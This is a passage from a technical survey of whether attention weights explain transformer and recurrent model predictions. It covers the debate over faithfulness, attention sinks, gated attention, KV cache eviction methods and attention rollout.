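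Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights varied. On the SST film reviews, the weights stayed similar. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied a lot between ordinary training runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts are less remarkable than they seemed. But if two equally accurate models highlight different words in the same note, a heat map from one of them reflects that model's training run as well as the note.

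The adversarial weights in the table come from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each of the four data sets, they found a model with an F1 score similar to the original's and weights that differed by more than 0.4 on the scale, which ends at about 0.69. They accepted that this lends some support to Jain and Wallace, but thought that searching for weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

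The adversarial weights guided the simpler model badly on three of the four data sets. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights from ordinary training carry real information about which words matter. The exception was Anemia, where the adversarial weights scored 0.932 and the learned ones 0.931. To explain it, they pointed out that most Anemia texts belong to the positive class, that a few telling words tend to mark such texts, and that the adversarial weights had stayed closer to the originals than on the other data sets. But the distance from the originals was only slightly smaller, at about 0.58 for Anemia and more than 0.61 for the others, so the explanation is not very satisfying.

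On IMDb, however, the adversarial model itself scored 0.905, as good as the original, with the same training setting that produced the adversarial weights in the table. Its weights worked well in that model and were a poor guide only for a model that processes each word separately. This is probably because many hidden states in a recurrent network carry information about the whole review, so the model can attend to an informative state even when the word at that position is uninformative.

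Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) found evidence for this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weights and estimated how much each group reveals about the model's output. In ordinary models with a recurrent encoder and additive attention, states with larger weights revealed more, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in models trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, so the adversarial weights still tracked informative hidden states. If so, the guide test shows that learned weights usually point to useful words, but not that they must do so for a model to work.

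### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention weights show which hidden states, rather than which words, matter to the layers that follow. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had one attention layer over words, while others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith changed weights only in the final attention layer of each model.

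In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision for 9.2% of texts from Yahoo Answers, 10.3% from Amazon, 10.4% from Yelp and 14.4% from IMDb. Serrano and Smith were surprised that the decision changed so rarely, since these models typically divide their attention among ten or fewer sentences.

Removing the most-attended sentence still changed the decision more often than removing a random one. For 8.7% of Yahoo Answers texts, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse was true for 1.3%. An unchanged decision also does not show that the model ignored the removed sentence. Serrano and Smith noted that several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

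Comparing rankings partly avoids this problem, because redundancy affects every ranking. Serrano and Smith ranked items by attention weight, by gradient and at random, then removed them from the top down until the decision changed. They reasoned that a good ranking should need few removals. The gradient measures how much the model's confidence in its decision would change if an attention weight changed slightly, so it reflects what the hidden state contains as well as its weight.

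Attention often did better than chance but worse than gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder that uses context, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention did for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. But in 14 of all 24 models, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the item with the largest gradient. Attention weights were therefore reasonably good at picking out one important item, but worse at identifying a group of items that together determined the decision.

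The encoder made a large difference here as well. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words from texts that could be hundreds of words long before the decision changed. When the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, they had to remove far fewer. When it used no context, they had to remove fewer still, and attention did as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations were also highest without context, so two different methods support the same explanation.

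Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model". They looked for decisive hidden states in individual texts. Wen and colleagues grouped hidden states from a whole data set, so the high correlations they found describe a model's general tendencies and need not conflict with Serrano and Smith's conclusion. Wen and colleagues also found that the weights were unreliable when they were close together. The average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for scaled dot products, the form that transformers use. Their data cannot show whether this difference would persist in a transformer.

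### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova took a third position. They observed that people in the debate mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the person asking was usually a model's developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed to find those words. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the hidden states may already mix information from several words. Bastings and Filippova also asked why researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

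Convenience is a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model. Bibal and colleagues replied that a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could also serve as an explanation. That is a reason to hope the weights are faithful, but it isn't evidence that they are. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding that attribution methods matched words with their translations better than attention did, even in machine translation, where researchers first visualised attention. They also cite work showing that models can be trained to give little attention weight to words they rely on.

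Bastings and Filippova deliberately did not endorse a particular attribution method. The choice matters more for transformers, because the methods agreed so little with one another on DistilBERT. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledged that a list of scores, one per word, cannot fully explain how a complex model combined those words. They still saw good uses for attention. For instance, researchers may want to understand what an attention head does, and in one experiment people completed a task faster with the help of attention that had been trained on human annotations.

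For the developer's question, Bastings and Filippova seem to be right that attention has no special claim to be a measure of influence. Attention weights may still be informative, but anyone who wants to use them this way has to show that they predict influence, as they would for any other method.

### What carries over to transformers

Researchers sometimes apply the 2019 results directly to transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), for example, restates the consistency and exclusivity requirements and argues that attention's failure to meet them undermines raw attention maps as faithful causal explanations. The conclusion may be right, but the 2019 experiments don't establish it, because they used recurrent classifiers, which differ from transformers in ways that affect both premises.

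The largest difference is how much the model needs attention. In a classifier that reads a single text, the attention layer often has no query that depends on another text, so the score for each position depends only on the hidden state there. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) shows that such a layer acts as a gate, scaling each hidden state up or down. It argues that this is why shuffling the weights made little difference in classification, and that the result doesn't extend to text generation or tasks with paired texts, where the weights depend on more than the hidden state at each position.

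The evidence for this is mixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the attention weights considerably affected the model's answers to questions about CNN articles, as the argument would predict. But the weights on that task agreed with gradients even less than on most of the classification tasks, at 0.20, so attention can matter a great deal to a model's answer and still rank the words poorly.

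In a transformer, the attention scores come from queries that vary with the text, and a standard transformer has no recurrent network to carry information between positions. Neely and colleagues showed the effect of this by training both of their models with equal attention weights and with ordinary ones, and measuring accuracy.

| Task | Recurrent model, equal weights | Recurrent model, ordinary weights | DistilBERT, equal weights | DistilBERT, ordinary weights |
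|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.599 | 0.779 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.770 | 0.871 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.890 |

On MultiNLI, DistilBERT lost 18 points when its attention weights were made equal, while the recurrent model lost less than one. The recurrent model also read both sentences in each pair, but its attention to each sentence didn't depend on the other, so a task with two texts doesn't necessarily make attention important. The comparison probably overstates how much DistilBERT depends on attention, because earlier training had shaped its other parameters to work with ordinary attention weights. On film reviews, DistilBERT lost only about one point. The objection that attention is unnecessary therefore applies much less to transformers in general, but it may still apply when the task is easy.

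The problem of mixed hidden states does apply to transformers, and is more serious there. Jain and Wallace's attention layer came after one encoder. In a transformer, every layer after the first attends to hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed, so a late layer's weight on a position is even weaker evidence about the word originally there.

Exclusivity fails in transformers too, for much the same reason. A head in the 2017 model outputs a vector of 64 entries. Carathéodory's theorem implies that any weighted average of value vectors this size can be reproduced exactly from at most 65 of them. In a text of 100 tokens, we could therefore set at least 35 of the last position's weights to zero, adjust the others, and leave that head's output unchanged. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention as an explanation by removing this kind of ambiguity. It transforms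 the weights so that a given output determines them uniquely, while they remain shares that add up to one.

Jain and Wallace's classifier passed everything through a single attention layer. In a transformer, other heads may supply the same information, and the residual stream carries each position's own state past the attention layer. So if changing one head's weights doesn't change the output, that shows little about attention in the model as a whole. A language model also has many more possible outputs than a two-class classifier. Serrano and Smith warned that checking whether the decision changes would be too crude a test where almost any change could alter the output.

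Kadem and Zheng say the dispute is one reason researchers moved from looking at attention weights to intervening on attention heads. More recently, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the earlier studies mostly used encoder models for classification. It instead shifts attention inside language models that generate text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, to test whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

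## Why a large weight can contribute little

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and some vectors are much longer than others. This is why token 1 in the three-token example adds less to the output than token 2 despite its larger weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product instead of the weight alone. They wrote a head's output at position i as a sum over the positions j that it can read:

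yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives it. The function f turns the hidden state into a value vector and multiplies it by the head's output matrix, W_O. Some models also add a learned constant, b_V, to every value. A model normally sums the weighted values before applying W_O, but applying W_O to each value separately gives the same result. The head's output is therefore a sum with one term per position, and each term is that position's contribution.

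### Length and projection

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a contribution by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, where we ignore the output matrix, the three lengths are 0.08, 0.37 and 0.06.

A contribution's length doesn't depend on its direction, so two long contributions that point opposite ways both count as large even if they cancel out. An alternative is to project each contribution onto the head's total output, which keeps only the part along the output's direction. For a contribution c and output y, the projected share is (c · y) / (y · y). The shares add up to 1 because the contributions add up to y.

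| Token | Weight | Contribution | Length | Share of total length | Projected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | (0, 0.37) | 0.37 | 73% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.06 | 12% | 13% |

Token 1 ranks second by length but last by projection. This is because the output, about (0.12, 0.42), points mostly along the second entry, where token 1 adds nothing.

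Projected shares can be negative. If token 3's value were (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1), its contribution would have the same length, but the shares would be 2%, 113% and −15%. A negative share means that the token's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the head's output, which neither a weight nor a length can show.

### Separators in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence contained two consecutive paragraphs and was at most 128 tokens long. BERT puts a special token at the start of each sequence and a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had already found that separators, full stops and commas receive very large weights, and that changing the weights on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

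Separators, the starting token, commas and full stops generally contributed little. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector f(x) was −0.69, so the separators with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the starting token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

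For ordinary words, then, weight and vector length were almost unrelated. Vector lengths in a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, so a word with four times the weight of another would rarely contribute less. In BERT, a heat map of weights is therefore most misleading about special tokens and punctuation. It also overstates the contribution of common words relative to rare ones, because words that were rarer in BERT's training data tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

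The same study trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word to a German word. It tried two methods, picking the German word with the largest weight or the one with the longest contribution, and compared the matches from each with alignments made by people. The error rates below are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Best layer | Average over layers |
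|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8 | 68.5 |
| Length of contributions | 25.0 | 60.4 |

Contributions did better than weights, and in the best layer they beat fast_align, a standard alignment program with an error rate of 28.4. GIZA++, another standard program, had an error rate of 21.0. But the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure. These figures are for aligning German words with the English word that the model had just read. For the word it was about to write, the best layer's error rate was 41.4 with contributions and 47.7 with weights. Agreement with human alignments does not test faithfulness, but it is hard to see why contributions would match them better if they carried less information about what the head passes on.

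### How researchers found attention sinks

In language models that generate text, the first token usually receives large attention weights but contributes little, as separators do in BERT. Researchers had noticed this pattern by 2019 and called it "null attention". Xiao, Tian and colleagues, who came across it while trying to save memory, introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023).

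A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. For the small model Phi-3-mini, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes, compared with about 7 for the model itself, according to *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026). An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

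Xiao and colleagues found that this fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of memory. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, on a 65,000-token book. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the opening positions, but their content mattered little.

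In Llama-2-7B, nearly all heads beyond the first two layers put most of their weight on the first token. Removing that token takes away most of the softmax denominator, so the weights on the remaining tokens rise sharply. The damage from removing initial tokens varied a lot between models. In one test, keeping four of them lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.90 to 12.12 for Falcon-7B.

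### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues argued that attention sinks arise because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. The spare weight tends to go to the first token because every later position can attend to it.

This explanation works only if the sink's value vector is small, since otherwise the head would add the sink's content everywhere. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proved that if a head gives at least 90% of its weight to one token and outputs zero, that token's value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest value vector among the other tokens. The other tokens share at most 10% of the weight, which limits how much of the sink's contribution they can cancel.

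Measurements in language models mostly agree. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, examined LLaMA2-7B-chat and found two sinks near the start of each text whose value vectors were close to zero in most heads from layer 3 onwards. The exceptions were some heads in the last layer, where the second sink had a smaller weight but a much longer value vector than other tokens.

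*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B whose effect depends on the previous token. When that token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-text token the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim about tasks like this, where a trigger determines what the model should do.

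Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many idle heads benefits a model by limiting how much attention mixes information between positions, since too much mixing makes the hidden states hard to tell apart. They derived an upper bound on how strongly a small change to one token can affect another token's final state. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the products. When a sink takes most of the weight at every step, these products shrink. The bound leaves out the effect of the change on the attention weights themselves.

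They supported this account with several experiments:

- **Changing a word.** When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had removed the beginning-of-text token.
- **Comparing model sizes.** In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.
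- **Training on longer texts.** They trained small models from scratch on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became more common as the length increased.

The training runs are the best evidence, because the models differed in little besides context length and all predicted text about equally well. The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence because it may have compared a working model with a badly damaged one. In other training runs, removing a beginning-of-text token that had always come first raised the model's prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and Gemma 7B may depend on the token in the same way. The Llama comparison is also weaker, because models of different sizes differ in much more than their need to limit mixing.

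The two accounts are compatible, because one describes what a single head achieves by attending to a sink and the other why a deep model might need many heads to do so. Neither implies that the first token has to be special. Models that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed beginning-of-text token put their sink on whatever token came first.

Sinks also behave differently across architectures. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks over several steps and let each position attend in both directions. Their sinks move between steps, and masking the main ones does little harm, as *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work. Even in ordinary language models, the heads that attend most to sinks lie in highly redundant parts of the network. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the first token may matter to the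 model as a whole even though many of the heads attending to it are expendable.

### Sinks that carry information

We can't always ignore a sink. Fesser and colleagues studied image transformers and found two kinds of sink that look the same on a heat map. One kind has a value near zero, so the head adds almost nothing. The other has a value of ordinary length, so the head adds roughly the same vector to many positions, which can spread information about the whole image. In the model DINOv2-G, the first kind was concentrated in early and middle layers and the second in deeper ones.

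They tested this by intervening on the sinks. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's final hidden states, but giving it an ordinary value, or blocking attention to it, disrupted them. Removing what a sink of the second kind contributed did change the final states. Image transformers have no causal mask, so language models may have a different balance of the two kinds. But the experiment shows that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a sink is passing on information.

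### Designs that reduce sinks

If sinks exist because weights must add up to one, relaxing that rule should make them unnecessary. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets all the weights be close to zero when every score is very negative. If three tokens each have a score of −3, an ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while Miller's version gives each about 0.04.

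Xiao and colleagues tried this in a model with 160 million parameters and found that the model still relied on several initial tokens. Adding a learned placeholder token to the start of every training text worked better. The resulting model needed to keep only that one initial token in memory.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, go further than Miller by giving each head a learned number in its softmax denominator. This lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model adds one extra score to the tokens' scores, applies the softmax, and discards the extra score's share without rescaling the rest (*Heads of Security*, 2026). If the extra score in our example were 2.83, the same as token 1's, the weights would fall from 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05 to 0.43, 0.11 and 0.03. The head's output would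 point the same way but be only 57% as long. If a visualisation tool rescales such weights to add up to one, it hides how active the head was.

gpt-oss still has sinks on the first token, particularly in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is because the extra score has no value vector. A head can use the extra score to add less to the hidden states, but to add a constant vector it can still use the first token. If this hypothesis is right, some first-token sinks in language models do add something to the hidden states.

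Gated attention has been more effective. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the hidden state at the position doing the attending. A head can then do nothing by closing its gate. In their models with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token changed as follows:

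| Design | Share on the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% |
| Same gate values for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% |

This is good evidence for the do-nothing account. The sink almost disappeared when each head could switch itself off at particular positions, and shrank much less when the gate could not depend on the head or the input. Gating also slightly improved the model's predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Two other models, one gated and one ordinary, scored almost the same on a test of long texts at 32,000 tokens. After Qiu and colleagues extended their context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Sinks may therefore do little harm at the text lengths a model was trained on.

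Sinks often accompany massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in the hidden states. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these entries appear abruptly in one layer instead of building up gradually. In the experiment, gating the values shrank them from about 1,053 to 125 but left the first token with 30% of the attention, so sinks don't require massive activations.

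A gated model's heat map looks cleaner, but it still doesn't show how much each position contributes. That contribution is the position's attention weight times its value vector, multiplied by the gate and then by the output matrix. The gate values averaged only 0.12, and a head whose gate is nearly closed adds very little, however sharply it attends to a word. Fesser and colleagues also found that gating removed the do-nothing sinks from image transformers but increased the number of information-carrying ones. *Softpick* (2025) instead replaces the softmax with a rectified version that avoids sinks, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

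### Choosing what to drop from memory

Engineers who want to shrink the KV cache have to guess which tokens a model doesn't need. Many methods keep the tokens with the largest attention weights, so the methods' performance is a practical test of how informative the weights are.

Guo and colleagues compared two such methods with versions that multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector, measured as the sum of its entries' absolute values. With half the tokens kept in memory, the value-aware versions scored higher on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks, depending on the method and the model. The gains were mostly small. LLaMA2-7B-chat averaged 32.7 points with all tokens in memory, 31.8 with the weight-based method H2O, and 32.2 with H2O's value-aware version.

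Their rule had an awkward exception. Sinks have tiny values and so look worthless by contribution, but dropping them would have wrecked the model. Guo and colleagues therefore always kept the first few tokens, whatever their scores. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use shows why this was necessary. When a head loses a token with weight p and value v, its output a changes by exactly

p / (1 − p) × (a − v)

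The first factor reflects the weight that moves to the other tokens. The second is the difference between the output and the removed token's value. For our three tokens, the changes have lengths of 1.39, 0.36 and 0.05, and they rank in the same order as the weights. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero, removing it changes the output by 4a, which makes the output five times as long even though the sink contributed nothing to it.

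Zhang and colleagues scored each token by the size of this change and kept only 5% of the cache for texts of 128,000 tokens. They compared their method, DropKV, with four others: StreamingLLM, which keeps the first and the most recent tokens; SnapKV, which uses attention weights; and two methods that also take values into account. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding items hidden in a long text.

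| Method | Uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Mistral-7B-512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | – | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| StreamingLLM | Position | 17.0 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| SnapKV | Weights | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV | Weights and values | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| AnDPro | Weights and values | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| DropKV | Weights and values | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Choosing which cache entries to keep by attention weight worked far better than choosing by position. The models kept most of their score even after losing 95% of their cache. This counts against dismissing weights entirely, and against the warning in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that such methods wrongly assume attention tracks causal importance. The assumption seems good enough for many of these tasks. But scores fell sharply on some tasks despite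 the high averages. On one that required finding a hidden item, Qwen scored 99.6 with its full cache, 81.6 with DropKV and only 16.4 with SnapKV.

Taking values into account doesn't always help. CriticalKV, which does so, performed slightly worse than SnapKV on Llama and slightly better on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to its loose approximation of the change in the output. DropKV's lead over SnapKV was smaller on more realistic tasks, at 1.1 to 1.6 points.

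Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, obtained similarly mixed results. They followed attention from token to token over several steps, multiplied the result by the length of the value vector, and always kept the sinks. With 90% of the cache removed, their main method scored 3.7 points higher than SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 points higher on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma-3-12B, it scored 1.5 points lower than SnapKV, and TOVA, which relies on the current attention weights, did best. Because the method combines multi-step attention with value-vector length, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the values.

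These experiments are limited as evidence about influence in the same way as experiments that block attention to a passage. The model processes the whole prompt before dropping any tokens' keys and values, so a good score afterwards shows only that it no longer needed the ones it dropped.

### What contributions leave out

Scoring tokens one at a time ignores how they combine. If a head loses two tokens whose removal would push its output in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes were aligned well enough to rule out complete cancellation in 77 to 91% of the combinations of layer, head and position they examined, depending on the model. In sets small enough to try every possibility, their choice of which tokens to remove typically disturbed the output at most 16% more than the best choice.

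Cancellation between heads is harder to see. One head may write a vector that another head in the same layer partly cancels. If a token contributes (0, 0.4) through one head and (0, −0.3) through another, the lengths add up to 0.7, but the layer's output changes by only 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues accounted for this by summing a token's contributions over all heads in a layer before measuring the length. For the same reason, *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) argues for measuring a token's importance across a whole layer. Neither approach detects when a later layer cancels what an earlier one wrote.

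Projecting contributions onto the head's output doesn't solve the problem of direction either, because the rest of the model may depend on a different direction. In our example, the choice between "yes" and "no" depends only on the second entry of the head's output, so a contribution of (0.5, 0) would make no difference to the answer, even though it would be longer than any of the three tokens' contributions.

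A token can contribute a lot without influencing the answer. Token 2 has the longest contribution and the largest projected share, and it supplies almost 90% of the entry that decides the answer, but the model outputs "no" with or without it.

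## From hidden states back to words

Contributions and attention weights both belong to positions in the text, but in later layers the hidden state at each position mixes information from several words. To find out which words a weight in a later layer reflects, we have to trace that information back through the earlier layers.

Suppose a model with two layers of one head each processes a text of three tokens. In layer 1, token 2 attends only to token 1, while tokens 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. In layer 2, token 3 attends only to token 2. Token 3's attention weight on token 1 is 0 in both layers, but information about token 1 can still reach token 3, because layer 1 can copy it to position 2 and layer 2 can copy it from there to position 3. A heat map of token 3's attention in the top layer would show only token 2.

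### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to small changes in each input embedding, then converted the results into shares that add up to 100% for each hidden state. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so even 10.7% is about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, a token from another position had the largest share in 30% of cases.

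The original words were still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from final hidden states back to input embeddings and picked the closest token in the same text, which was correct 93% of the time. The word printed beside a late-layer weight is therefore not arbitrary. This shows that the hidden state still contains the word, but not that a head attending to that position uses it. In the three-token relay, token 2 might be perfectly recoverable from position 2 while the second head copies only what came from token 1.

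### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. One of them, attention rollout, treats the weights as the proportions in which each layer mixes the hidden states below it. It averages the weights over heads to get one matrix A per layer. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own state past the attention part, rollout replaces A with (A + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies these matrices across all layers.

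In the relay, token 3's state after layer 2 comes half from position 2 and half from token 3 itself. The state at position 2 had already come half from token 1 and half from token 2. Token 3's state therefore comes 0.25 from token 1, 0.25 from token 2 and 0.5 from token 3.

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token separately, it calculates the most that could flow from that token to the final position. The narrowest pipe on a path limits how much the path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the relay, flow gives all three tokens 0.5.

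Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" token, ranked the tokens by the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared this ranking with each method's. The table gives the average rank correlations when each method stops at a given layer.

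| Layer | Raw attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both methods did far better than raw last-layer weights, the comparison Abnar and Zuidema emphasise. However, raw first-layer weights did almost as well as either method, at 0.69. This makes sense if mixing is the problem, since first-layer weights still refer to single words, but it also means that one could get nearly the same ranking without tracing anything. On DistilBERT, where the comparison was with gradients, all three methods did badly, with raw last-layer weights scoring 0.09, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14.

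### Where rollout breaks down

Rollout gives attention and the residual stream equal shares, however long their vectors are. If each attention output in the relay were only a ninth as long as the vector already at that position, a split of 0.1 to 0.9 would be more accurate, and token 1's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. Rollout also ignores value vectors. If token 1's value vector in layer 1 were zero, no information about token 1 would reach position 2, but its share would still be 0.25.

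Rollout also leaves out feed-forward layers, which can amplify or erase what attention has brought to a position. Averaging over heads is another problem because it can create paths that carry no information. For example, one head may copy a noun's number to position 2, while the heads that later attend to position 2 read only its tense. Flow has all of these weaknesses too. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe how attention passes information along, not how the hidden states change.

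In language models with a causal mask, rollout is biased toward the first token, because the first position can attend only to itself and any share that reaches it stays there. If every position in a three-token text divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can read, in each of 12 layers, rollout attributes 0.94 of token 3 to token 1, 0.05 to token 2 and 0.01 to token 3 itself, although no head gave the first token more weight than any other token it could read. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models had no causal mask, warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens that each position can read. Attention sinks on the first token would increase the bias.

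Rollout can work better in image models, which usually have no causal mask. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used a small vision transformer to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They blanked out parts of each image in order of importance and tracked the model's confidence, so a lower score means the method ranked the parts better. Rollout scored 0.211 and the last layer's attention 0.367. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and needs no access to the model's internals, scored about 0.1. They also compared types of model, each with its own explanation method, and that comparison reversed when they blurred the image instead of blanking it, so these scores depend heavily on how the test removes information.

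### Different weights, same head output

As Carathéodory's theorem implies, even a single head's output may not determine its weights. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The difference between the two sets of weights is 0.3 × (1, −2, 1). Its entries add up to zero, so the new weights still sum to one, and its dot product with the values is also zero, so the output stays the same.

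Brunner and colleagues proved that an attention head's weights can change without affecting its output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a value vector by more than one. With n tokens and d entries, the weights can change this way in at least n − d − 1 independent directions, or 935 for a thousand tokens and values of 64 entries. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in one of these directions leaves them all positive. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, though, the weights may only be able to change very slightly.

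Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, leaving what they called effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. In BERT, the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared, which is consistent with the separators' short value vectors. But effective attention can be negative and need not add up to one, problems that *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* set out to fix. In the example, effective attention also ranks token 3 first, although one of the two heads gave that token only a fifth of its attention. It describes the smallest weights overall that could produce the output, not how the head distributed its attention.

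Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head must compute its weights from queries and keys, whose size limits the patterns it can form across a whole text. They took a sample of film reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review that gave the same output. None of these sets could have come from queries and keys of 64 entries.

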